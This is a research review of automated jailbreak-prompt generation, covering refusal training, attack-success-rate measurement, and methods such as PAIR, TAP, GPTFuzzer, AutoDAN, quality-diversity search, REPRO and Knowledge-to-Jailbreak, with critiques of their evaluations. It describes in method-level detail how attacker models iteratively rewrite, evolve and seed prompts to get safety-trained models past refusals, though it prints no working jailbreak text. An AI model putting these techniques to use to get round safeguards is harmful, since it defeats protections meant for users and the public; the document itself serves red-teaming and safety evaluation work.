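# Automated generation of jailbreak prompts with outside knowledge

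## Jailbreak prompts, automated testing and outside knowledge

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People found the first ones by hand, through trial and error. Researchers now also generate them automatically, using one language model to write prompts against another, so that developers can learn where a model fails to refuse. Many of these generators use only the request and what the attacking model learned in training. A growing number also use outside knowledge, which can be facts about a subject, written descriptions of known techniques, or records of earlier attempts.

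### Refusal and how it breaks

Developers teach refusal after a model's main training run. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on harmful queries paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide the language model's training. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes a variant in which an AI system judges harmlessness using a written set of rules.

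Models learn partly from the wording of such examples. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal, the rejection of harmless questions, to innocent phrases in the harmful training queries that the model came to associate with refusing. Jailbreaks often depend on the reverse error, in which the model answers a harmful request because it lacks the usual cues. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's o3 model. It answered in full when they asked for pyrotechnics information as a dry engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly blunter words.

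For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. In OpenAI's tests, this improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. No training method yet solves the problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and cautioned against treating any of the three methods as a reliable defence.

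Developers also put protective layers around the model. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 lists classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training. A tester who queries the finished product tests all the active layers at once.

A model's responses to plain harmful requests are a poor guide to how it handles disguised ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, using eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. They sent each system 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then altered with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts than to the originals, possibly because they had learned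 to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

Deliberate probing of this sort is called red teaming. Developers do it to find weaknesses before release, and outside bodies do it to check developers' claims. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested, although for some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another, and the two were released six months apart. Resistance also varies widely between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) priced reliable jailbreaks that got four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score if only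 refusals counted, so the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) credits models both for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones, including under common adversarial techniques.

Human testers are inventive but slow, and they cover the range of possible attacks unevenly. Automated search covers far more of that range, but Lin and colleagues found that its attacks tend to be less varied, and suggested using known strategies to guide it. Most methods that draw on outside knowledge are attempts to do this.

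### The generation loop

Nearly all automated methods share one loop. It begins with a request from a test set that the target model (the model under test) should refuse. The attacker model, a second language model, writes a candidate prompt meant to get the target to answer that request. The target responds, and a judge, which may be another language model or a trained classifier, scores the response. The attacker model then receives the prompt, the response and the score, and writes the next candidate. The loop stops when a prompt succeeds or when the query budget, the number of calls to the target allowed for each request, runs out.

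The judge has to compare the response with the original request, not with the rewritten prompt. Otherwise the attacker model could drift towards a harmless question, and the judge could count a full answer to it as a successful jailbreak.

Lin and colleagues divide any search for jailbreak prompts into the set of candidates it can try, the goal that guides it, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. Methods differ most in the operation. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model rewrites a prompt after reading the target's last refusal. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) generates several rewrites of each candidate and drops the weak ones. Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and make new ones by altering or combining the best.

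In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran several kinds of attack on recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and an attacker model without safety training. Against Claude Opus 4.8, TAP, which uses the target's responses to rewrite its prompts, succeeded on 8.52% of requests. Fixed disguises that ignore those responses, such as ciphers and stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of rewriting, so allowing many more rounds added little.

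### Attack success rate

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR. Take n requests and a budget of K attempts on each. Let s(i,k) be the judge's score for the response to attempt k on request i, and let θ be the score that counts as success. Then

ASR@K = (number of requests i for which the largest of s(i,1), …, s(i,K) is at least θ) / n

ASR is the share of requests whose best score within the budget reaches the threshold. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 200 requests, and 130 requests yield at least one success. ASR@10 is 65%, even if only 180 of the 2,000 attempts worked. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses this rule. Its attacker model writes ten prompts per request, and one success among them is enough. Some studies divide by attempts instead of requests. In Franco, a request tried under six disguises counts six times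 in the denominator.

The number of attempts allowed has a large effect on the success rate. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a 5.7% chance that Gemini 4 Neon breaks within one attempt on chemical misuse, and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every request carried exactly that chance, ten independent attempts would raise the rates to about 44% and 13%. Real requests vary in difficulty, which lowers these figures. If 5.7% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5.7% for any number of attempts. The reason to build a loop is that an attacker model that learns from each refusal can do better than independent attempts would.

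*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between jailbreak methods can mislead badly when the methods get different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, the better method's 89% success rate was based on the best of 392 responses per request, while the other's 31% came from a single response. The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified prompts, sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. The 83% is weak evidence about current systems, because Llama 2 is an old model and many of the 160 prompts asked for nothing that any usage policy forbids. Method comparisons should still require a generator that gets ten attempts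 to beat ten plain repetitions of the request.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score required to count an attack as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) cut one ASR from 4.6% to 1.3% just by requiring the top score on a five-point scale instead of a 3.

### What the tester can see

Methods also differ in the access they assume. White-box methods assume the tester can inspect the target model's internals. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts white-box attacks by whether they use gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output), the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the ability to retrain the model. The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, attaches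 a string of tokens to the request and uses the gradient at each step to guide which tokens it swaps.

A black-box tester can only send text and read what comes back. Anyone testing a commercial model through its public interface is in this position, as were Franco and the MLCommons group. Transfer falls between white-box and black-box testing, because the tester develops prompts on an open model and then sends them to a closed one.

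The loop described above needs only black-box access, and methods with outside knowledge mostly assume no more than that. Knowing beforehand what tends to work helps a black-box tester more than a tester with access to gradients, which show at every step how to change the prompt. A refusal gives much less information, often only that the attempt failed, and each one uses up a query.

### Three kinds of outside knowledge

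This report calls knowledge "outside" when it is kept in a knowledge store, a collection separate from the target model that the generator can consult and that people or programs can edit. The attacker model in *Non-cooperative Games* also improves with experience, but training stores that experience in its weights, where nobody can read it or replace a single item. PAIR's running history of refusals is readable but is used for only one request, so it counts as outside knowledge only if the method keeps it for later requests.

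Domain knowledge consists of facts about a subject such as medicine or finance. Testing whether a hospital's chatbot will give dangerous advice about medicines requires questions that a pharmacist would recognise as dangerous, and a general-purpose attacker model may lack the knowledge to write them. Domain knowledge may also help testers phrase questions as a specialist would. In the o3 example, technical phrasing alone changed whether the model answered, so a test set written only in lay language can miss failures that a specialist's question would expose.

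Attack know-how is knowledge of technique, not subject matter. An entry might be a paragraph describing how a technique rewrites a request, or a program that does the rewriting. *AutoRISE* (2026), a system in which an AI agent revises the attack strategy, starts from nine techniques with adjustable weights. Franco's results give a rough idea of how well know-how can work without any search. One attack applied known strategies of human persuasion once, with no feedback from the target. It succeeded on 7.63% of requests against Claude Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% for TAP. Against the older Fable 5, it succeeded on 0.42%, compared with 5.02% for TAP. How well a stored technique works evidently depends a great deal on the target, though some of the difference between the two targets may come from the attacker model, which Franco replaced between the two rounds.

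Records of earlier attempts contain the request, the prompt, the response, the score, and the model that produced the response. They are the easiest kind of outside knowledge to collect because the loop generates them anyway, and the failures are informative too. But they are tied to particular requests and models, so several methods distil them into know-how. *SRTJ* (2026), for instance, works under a fixed query budget and turns accumulated experience into strategies meant to carry over to other requests and targets, without retraining any model.

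### Finding the right entry

A store of nine entries fits whole in the attacker model's prompt, but a store of thousands does not, so the method has to select entries. The standard tool for this is the text embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that a trained encoder computes from a passage. The encoder is trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. Programs commonly compare two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common.

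*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits documents into chunks, embeds each chunk and stores the results in a database. When a query arrives, the program embeds it too, finds the k closest chunks and pastes them into the language model's prompt. RAG is attractive because a new fact or technique can be added as a database entry, without retraining the model.

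Suppose a new request has a similarity of 0.82 to the entry for technique A and 0.41 to the entry for technique B. With k = 1, the attacker model receives only technique A. A may not be the better choice, because cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning, and a technique filed under a similar topic may still fail on this request or this target.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples that link named things, such as (drug A, interacts with, drug B). A program can follow these links to combine facts that no single passage states together, which similarity search does poorly. Domain knowledge fits a graph most naturally, but a graph can also hold know-how. Lin and colleagues mention a method that takes random walks through knowledge graphs built from existing jailbreaks, collecting fragments to combine.

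### Poisoned knowledge bases are a different subject

Research on a separate threat uses the same vocabulary. Many deployed models use RAG themselves to answer from company documents or web pages. An adversary who can plant text in those sources may be able to change the answers, a threat that Palanisamy and colleagues survey as poisoning. Wu and colleagues list planting content in a model's knowledge sources among black-box jailbreaks, so a search for "jailbreak" and "retrieval" returns papers on both topics.

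In poisoning, the adversary attacks the target's knowledge base and needs a way to write to it. The person who receives the corrupted answer may have asked an innocent question. In knowledge-based prompt generation, the knowledge base belongs to the tester, and the target receives only the finished prompt.

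## Search by mutation and evolution

Researchers usually compare knowledge-based generators with an older family of methods, which vary candidate prompts, keep the variants that score well, and repeat. Mutation changes one candidate to get a new one, and crossover combines parts of two or more. The best-known systems date from 2023 and 2024. Their published success rates are out of date because the models they were tested on have since been replaced, but newer methods reuse their parts, and researchers still use these systems as baselines.

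### Fuzzing with a pool of templates

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models. Its inputs are templates, which are texts with a gap for a request. The pool starts with 77 templates written by people. In each round, GPTFUZZER picks a template, has ChatGPT change it, inserts the request and sends the result to the target model. It adds the new template to the pool if a judge counts the response as a success, and discards it otherwise.

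ChatGPT makes each change with one of five operators: write a new template in the same style, merge two templates, add text at the start, shorten, or rephrase.

The choice of template matters a great deal. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 47 of the 77 starting templates failed on every request. One standard rule for such choices, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each template the score

r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

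where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the number of rounds played and c is a constant. The r̄ term favours templates that have worked, and the square root favours templates the program has hardly tried. Yu and colleagues found that UCB still spent too much of its time on the descendants of a few early successes. Their own version arranges the templates as a family tree and walks down it by UCB score. It sometimes stops early, to give an ancestor another turn, and it cuts the reward for long lines of descent.

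With a limit of 50,000 queries across 100 requests, the best single template from this version succeeded on 60% of the requests, compared with 55% for UCB and 37% for random choice. Using all five operators also beat using any one alone. The best single operator, merge, reached 47%.

### Genetic algorithms

In each generation, a genetic algorithm scores every member of a population, picks parents with a bias towards high scores, and makes children from them by crossover and mutation. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds its first population by having a language model reword one well-known handwritten jailbreak prompt many times. A prompt's score is the logarithm of the probability that the target will open its response with a set phrase of agreement. Computing this score requires the target's next-word probabilities, so AutoDAN needs more than black-box access.

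The search runs on two levels. On the upper level, the units are sentences. The best few prompts pass unchanged into the next generation, a practice known as elitism. The program fills the remaining places by drawing parents, where parent i has probability

e^S(i) / Σ e^S(j)

and S is the score. A prompt that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. Parents swap sentences at several points, and a language model rewords some of the children. On the lower level, the units are words. Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with its value from the previous round, and high-scoring words replace near-synonyms elsewhere in the population.

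AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of 520 requests on Llama 2, compared with 45% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but a language model used as a second judge gave similar results.

Plain genetic algorithms are still in use. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of ten word strings that it appends to requests. Two parents exchange everything after a random cut, and mutation replaces one word at random. This version needs only the target's text responses. A response that contains a refusal phrase scores −1. Any other response scores its similarity to an expected harmful answer, minus its similarity to a standard refusal. This score cannot guide selection when the target refuses everything, because every candidate then scores −1.

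### Rewriting and tree search

PAIR replaces blind variation with an attacker model that reads the target's responses. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker sees all its earlier prompts in the same conversation, with the responses and scores. It assesses what improved, then writes the next prompt. The target sees each prompt with no history.

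Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, a total of at most 90 queries. They found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones, which fits Franco's much later finding that most successful searches need only one or two rounds of rewriting. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and on 48% against GPT-4, where each success took 23.7 queries on average. It succeeded on 4% against Llama 2 and on none against Claude 2. Greedy Coordinate Gradient used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on only 56% against Vicuna.

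TAP turns PAIR's single line of rewriting into a tree. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, describe four steps per round:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model drops the variations that are unlikely to work, before they cost any queries.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the responses.
4. If none succeeds, the highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round.

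Suppose three prompts survive and each gets four variations, making 12 candidates. If the evaluator drops five, the round uses seven queries, and the best three of the seven continue. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes the early filter as a check that the rewrite has stayed on topic, so the filter also removes prompts that have drifted towards a harmless question.

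On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries each, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed only branching, leaving one variation per prompt, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they removed only pruning, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

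All these searches select for whatever works best, so they tend to return many versions of the same trick. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to see its different weaknesses. Quality-diversity search therefore keeps the best candidate of each kind. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), is not specific to language models.

MAP-Elites is an algorithm that stores candidates in a grid, called the archive, whose axes are features the designer chooses. As *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes it, the program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, scores the result, and works out which cell the result belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the program stores the new candidate there, replacing any old one.

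An example archive has two subject categories and three techniques. Each number is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the response to the prompt in that cell.

| | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Category 2 | 0.55 | empty | 0.20 |

The program picks the category 1 prompt that uses technique B and mutates it. The child uses technique C on the same category and scores 0.45. The prompt already in that cell scores 0.10, so the child replaces it. The parent stays in its own cell. The QD-score, the sum of the scores in the archive, rises from 2.00 to 2.35. Coverage, the share of cells that hold a prompt, stays at five out of six.

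A search that keeps only the overall winner would have discarded the child, because 0.45 is less than 0.80. It would report only one weakness, technique A in category 1. If the developer then trains the model to refuse technique A and both prompts in that column stop working, that search has no working prompt left, but the archive still has the 0.45 prompt to build on.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied this algorithm to jailbreak prompts, typically with risk category and attack style as the axes. The program chooses a cell first and then asks a language model to rewrite a stored prompt to fit it, rather than mutating a prompt and then finding its cell. A measure of word overlap screens out near-copies. A judge then compares the response to the new prompt with the response to the prompt already in the cell, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response. A separate safety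 classifier helps decide which cells to work on, but not which prompts they keep. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the method, explains that rewriting across cells should help because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

Two later systems change what evolves. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short lists of choices, mainly a strategy and a way of encoding the text, and a program assembles a prompt from each list. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length give 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them and stopped finding new ones after about 20 generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same evasive kind of answer to every strategy, so every cell scored 0.4 out of 1 and the search had no differences in score to guide it. This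 small experiment used one placeholder request and a keyword judge that misread about 12% of the responses in a manual check, so its profiles of individual models are weak evidence. Uniform scores are a more general problem, which Anifer and colleagues would also face with any target that always refuses.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) evolves the attacker models themselves. Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more successful but also more repetitive, so the system trains several specialised attackers and rewards each for producing the requested risk category and attack style. A MAP-Elites grid stores the training examples. Compared with earlier ways of training attackers, this raised the QD-score by 26% and coverage by 28%. However, the system keeps what it learns in the attackers' weights rather than in a knowledge store.

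### REPRO

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) combines most of these parts in one system. It needs only black-box access, and its attacker, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, runs on a single consumer graphics card. In each generation, the program scores a population of 24 prompts, picks parents, and has the attacker model mutate and combine them. The attacker model also critiques the new prompts and discards weak ones before any queries are used on them. The three best prompts pass unchanged to the next generation.

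Mutation follows a named strategy from a library. REPRO weights each strategy by

w = 0.4 · p(1 + c) + 0.4 · r + 0.2 · √(ln N / n)

Here p is the strategy's estimated success rate, c is its average overall score, and r measures how well it matches the program's diagnosis of the last failure. The strategy has been used n times, and all strategies in the library have been used N times in total. The selection is Bayesian in that p is the mean of a probability distribution over the true success rate. This distribution starts out neutral for a new strategy and shifts as results come in.

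Suppose the strategies in the library have been used 100 times in total. Strategy A has been used 60 times and has p = 0.5, while strategy B has been used four times and has p = 0.4. If r is 0.5 for both, and c is set to zero for simplicity, A's weight is about 0.46 and B's is about 0.57. The program is more likely to choose B next, despite its lower success rate, because B has been tried so few times.

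For crossover, the attacker model reads two or three successful prompts, identifies what each contributes, and writes child prompts that combine them. GPTFuzzer had already used ChatGPT to merge pairs of templates, so Alotaibi and Ahmed overstate the novelty when they present this as the first crossover of several parents guided by a language model. REPRO adds the selection of parents by success and the analysis of why they worked.

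REPRO also has four objectives. A prompt should succeed, keep succeeding under different system prompts, avoid obvious warning signs, and be short. The program looks for prompts that no other prompt beats on all four, rather than adding them into a single score. The experiments measure only success, so there is no evidence yet about how well the other three work.

The reported success rate is 100% on all 36 target models, with a median of 24 queries per request in the 211 cases for which the researchers kept query logs. The first population also has 24 prompts, so more than half of those requests succeeded before any evolution took place. In most runs, up to eight of these starting prompts came from a cache of earlier successes. The hard cases took far more queries, up to 5,589.

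REPRO's reported 100% success rate comes from the same judge that stops the search when it accepts a response, so any response it wrongly accepts ends the search and counts as a success. To check the judge, a version of the open model Qwen3, the researchers had GPT-4 re-score 365 saved responses. They conclude that their judge was the stricter of the two, but their table of counts shows the opposite. As the table is labelled, Qwen3 accepted 237 responses, of which GPT-4 rejected 54, while GPT-4 accepted only six that Qwen3 had rejected. The labels also fit the sampling plan, which called for 70% successes. If the table is right, GPT-4 rejected about 23% of the successes in the sample, and REPRO's true rate could be well below 100%.

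The best evidence for the design comes from tests on 50 requests, with the cache switched off and a limit of 100 iterations. The full system succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-4o-mini and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates fell to 90% without crossover, and to 88% and 90% respectively with random choice of strategy. Removing the program's analysis of failures made no measurable difference. The samples are too small for any single comparison to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the differences on GPT-4o-mini are significant when taken together.

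### Knowledge in seeds, operators and categories

Experiments don't support a sharp division in which evolutionary search starts from nothing and knowledge-based generation starts from what people have learned. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on the 46 requests that had resisted every handwritten template on Llama 2, allowing up to 500 queries for each request and changing only the starting pool.

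| Starting templates | Requests solved | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Five most successful | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| All that had ever worked on this model | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 |

Every row uses the same algorithm, so the sixteenfold difference in queries comes entirely from what the tester knew beforehand. Finding the five best templates had taken 7,700 queries, because the researchers tried all 77 on 100 requests. Starting from those five instead of the full pool saved about 7,100 queries over the 46 requests. Such trial runs are worthwhile only if somebody uses the results again or if the runs are useful in themselves, as they were here, where they also solved the other 54 requests.

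AutoDAN shows the same dependence. In its basic form, it succeeded on 27% of requests against Llama 2 when it started from a generic prompt of similar length, and on 42% when it started from the famous handwritten prompt. The handwritten prompt alone succeeded on only 2%, so it was a useful starting point despite being nearly useless as an attack. The bottom row of GPTFuzzer's results shows the same pattern, since templates that had never worked still led to 21 successes.

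PAIR and TAP have no seed prompts, but their attacker models get long instructions. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets, each built around a different form of persuasion, with examples and explanations of why they might work. These instructions supply knowledge about how to attack a model, but they are the same for every request.

An archive's categories are also outside knowledge. Mitra took the six strategies from a taxonomy of known jailbreaks, and Wang and colleagues took their attack styles from Rainbow Teaming and extended the list. These lists make the search thorough within its categories but also limit it. A prompt that relied on a seventh strategy would have no cell in Mitra's archive, and the program cannot add one. Even Anifer and colleagues, whose random words contain hardly any outside knowledge, supply a list of refusal phrases and an example of the harmful answer they are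 looking for.

Evolutionary search therefore differs from knowledge-based generation in degree. In most evolutionary systems, the designer supplies the same knowledge for every request before the run, and the program never revises it. A knowledge-based generator looks up knowledge for each request and can add new entries. GPTFuzzer's growing pool is a small step in that direction, and REPRO goes much further. Its library has grown from 37 handwritten strategies to 58, because the attacker model writes a new one whenever the analysis of a failure shows that a strategy is needed that the library lacks. Later runs start with these additions. Other systems focus mainly on evolving stored strategies and programs.

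### The cost of starting again

The main drawback of search by mutation is that much of the work is wasted. PAIR and TAP begin every request with the same instructions and an empty history, so nothing found on one request helps with the next. Against Claude 2, PAIR was allowed up to 90 queries on each of 100 requests and succeeded on none. AutoDAN took about 715 seconds per request on one high-end graphics card, or more than four days for its 520 requests.

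Reusing the finished prompts helps, but how much depends on the target. Liu and colleagues took the prompt that AutoDAN had evolved for one request and tried it on the next 20. The success rate fell from 98% to 81% on Vicuna and from 61% to 28% on Llama 2. Prompts can be much less effective when moved to a different model. Those evolved on Llama 2 worked 73% of the time on Vicuna, while those evolved on Vicuna worked 6% of the time on Llama 2. PAIR's prompts also transferred unevenly. Of those that had worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna and 2% worked on Llama 2. Prompts that get past a strong target seem to carry over to weaker ones, which is less useful for testing a new and better-defended model.

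A tester can also search for one prompt that covers many requests, as GPTFuzzer does when it scores each template on all 100 requests at once. One search then serves many requests, but each candidate takes more computation to score. REPRO's search for a single prompt to cover 50 requests succeeded on all three models tried, but took up to 17 hours per model. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test whether those prompts work on requests outside the 50.

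A template can stop working when the model changes. Yu and colleagues give the example of one that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next until they added some text at the start. The old template was still useful, but only as material for a new search. They suggested storing successful templates so that later runs wouldn't have to start from scratch. REPRO's cache does this, which may account for a good part of the system's low median cost. The size of the effect is not yet known because the main experiments include no runs with an empty cache and a fresh library.

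## Generating test prompts from facts about a subject

Most of the searches described so far start from a fixed list of requests and look for wording that will get a model to answer them, so the list limits what a test can find. If the list contains no question about dangerous combinations of medicines, even a perfect search will not reveal whether the model answers such questions. Generators that use domain knowledge are meant to extend the list by turning facts about a subject into new harmful requests, usually with some disguise added.

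*Knowledge-to-Jailbreak* (Tu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to turn encyclopaedia passages into prompts. *StealthGraph* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a knowledge graph to choose subjects for a language model to write about, then had the model reword the results.

### Training a generator on passages

Tu and colleagues wanted a generator that reads a passage and writes a jailbreak prompt related to it. Training one takes thousands of passages paired with prompts that work, but existing collections contained only the prompts. They therefore worked backwards from the prompts to passages that might go with them.

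They took 12,974 prompts from six public test sets. More than three quarters came from one Chinese collection, and GPT-4 translated the Chinese prompts into English. For each prompt, a program searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, divided into passages of 100 tokens, for the passage with the closest embedding. The testing then had three stages:

1. The program sends the prompt alone to Llama 2 7B Chat. A judge, also a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, scores the response from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counts as a success.
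2. The program puts the passage in front of the prompt and tests the combination.
3. If the combination fails, a language model rephrases it and the program tests it again, for up to five rounds.

The researchers chose rephrasing after trying seven kinds of mutation on 231 prompts. It raised the judge's score by the most on average.

The successful pairs became training data for another Llama 2 7B model, which learned to produce the prompt when given the passage. A tester doesn't need to give the finished generator a request. Given a passage about an industrial chemical, for instance, it supplies both the harmful aim and the wording. A tester can replace Wikipedia with another source because the facts stay outside the model, but the technique is in the generator's weights rather than in a knowledge store.

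### Where the successes came from

Fewer than 5% of the prompts succeeded on their own. Attaching a passage raised the success rate to about 30%, and five rounds of rephrasing then raised it to 63%, or 8,210 successful prompts.

The rephrasing had the advantage of extra attempts. About 48% of the prompts that still failed with a passage attached succeeded within the five rounds, or roughly 12% a round if the rate was steady. Some of them might have worked if the program had simply sent them again, which is how Chouldechova and colleagues got a high success rate from the same model. Tu and colleagues don't report a success rate for rephrasing without a passage, so their data can't show how well rephrasing works by itself.

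It is also unclear why the passage helps. It may supply specialist context that makes a request look legitimate. According to *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when the same knowledge can serve legitimate and malicious purposes, and safety training that considers context makes the conflict worse. But any 100 tokens of ordinary prose might also distract the target from the harmful part of a prompt. Attaching a random passage to each prompt would help separate these explanations, but the 2024 experiments did not include this control.

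Distraction is hard to rule out in some of the published examples. In one, the passage describes a detective video game, and the closest prompt in the collection is a role-play about a weapon. Embedding search always returns the nearest prompt, even when none is a good match.

### Results against simpler methods

Tu and colleagues tested the generator on 1,718 passages and eight target models, two of which specialise in law and finance. They compared it with two methods that need no training. One sends the existing prompt closest to the passage, and the other sends that prompt with the passage in front of it. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, for the seven fields in the training data.

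| Target | Existing prompt | Passage plus existing prompt | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawChat 7B | 30 | 54 | 61 |
| FinanceChat 7B | 29 | 62 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 12 | 43 | 49 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 9 | 40 | 39 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91 | 94 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 39 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 31 | 39 |

The generator trained by Tu and colleagues beats unchanged prompts on every target except Vicuna. Compared with a passage plus an existing prompt, it wins on four targets, ties on one and loses on three. Tu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it significantly outperforms both simpler methods. On most targets, attaching the passage accounts for more of the gain than training the generator does.

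The generator compared less well with the passage-plus-prompt method in six fields that the researchers had left out of training. It did worse than that method on six of the eight targets, and its largest lead was four points, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These averages come from only 91 passages, 58% of them from a single field.

The comparison may be unfair to the generator because the researchers had originally picked the test passages to match prompts in their collection, so the simpler methods always had a suitable prompt to retrieve. A tester with new documents might not have one. On the other hand, the generator may have seen some of the test passages during training, since the researchers describe both an 80/20 split between training and test data and training on all 8,210 successful pairs.

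All these figures come from the first version of the paper, dated June 2024. A revised version followed in 2025.

### What the scores measure

The ASR in this study is the share of prompts that the target responds to instead of refusing, as determined by a trained classifier, so it includes harmless replies. On Llama 2 7B Chat, existing law prompts without a passage had an ASR of 85% but an average harmfulness score of 0.1 out of 10.

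A generator that works from passages is especially prone to this problem because there is no original request to compare the answer with. In a published law example, the existing prompt is a question about how to evade the police at protests and riots, and the target refuses to answer. The generator's prompt is an almost word-for-word copy of a passage about crowd control, followed by a question about how the police could keep a crowd out of a city. The target's answer, which could appear in a policing textbook, lists standard methods and advises using them proportionately.

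Tu and colleagues measured relevance by counting the words a prompt shares with its passage, so this kind of copying raises the score. In another example, the generator inserted the name of a news app from its passage into a stock role-play from the training data. The result was a request for false rumours about a celebrity. It shares many words with the passage but does not test knowledge of political economics, its assigned subject.

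The harmfulness score should be a better measure than ASR because it rates the content of the response. In the seven familiar fields, the generator averaged 4.0 or 4.1 on every target, while the same researchers had required a score above 5 for a success. The share of responses above 5 would be much more informative than the mean, because an average of 4 could come from no successes at all or, if scores are whole numbers, from two thirds of the responses scoring 6 and the rest 0.

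The harmfulness scores are also hard to reconcile with the ASR. On GPT-4, attaching a passage to existing prompts raised the ASR only from 29% to 31%, but raised average harmfulness from 0.5 to 3.9. If every refusal scored 0 and every other response scored the maximum of 10, the average would be only 3.1. Either the judge gave points to responses that the classifier counted as refusals, or the average leaves refusals out. The generator's average was also the same on all eight targets, at 8.0 in computer science and 5.8 in geography, although the targets range from small open models to GPT-4.

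One explanation is that the judge reacted to the prompt more than to the response. If so, the yields from data collection are also doubtful, because the same judge decided which prompts had succeeded. The rise from under 5% to about 30% is promising but needs to be repeated with a better judge.

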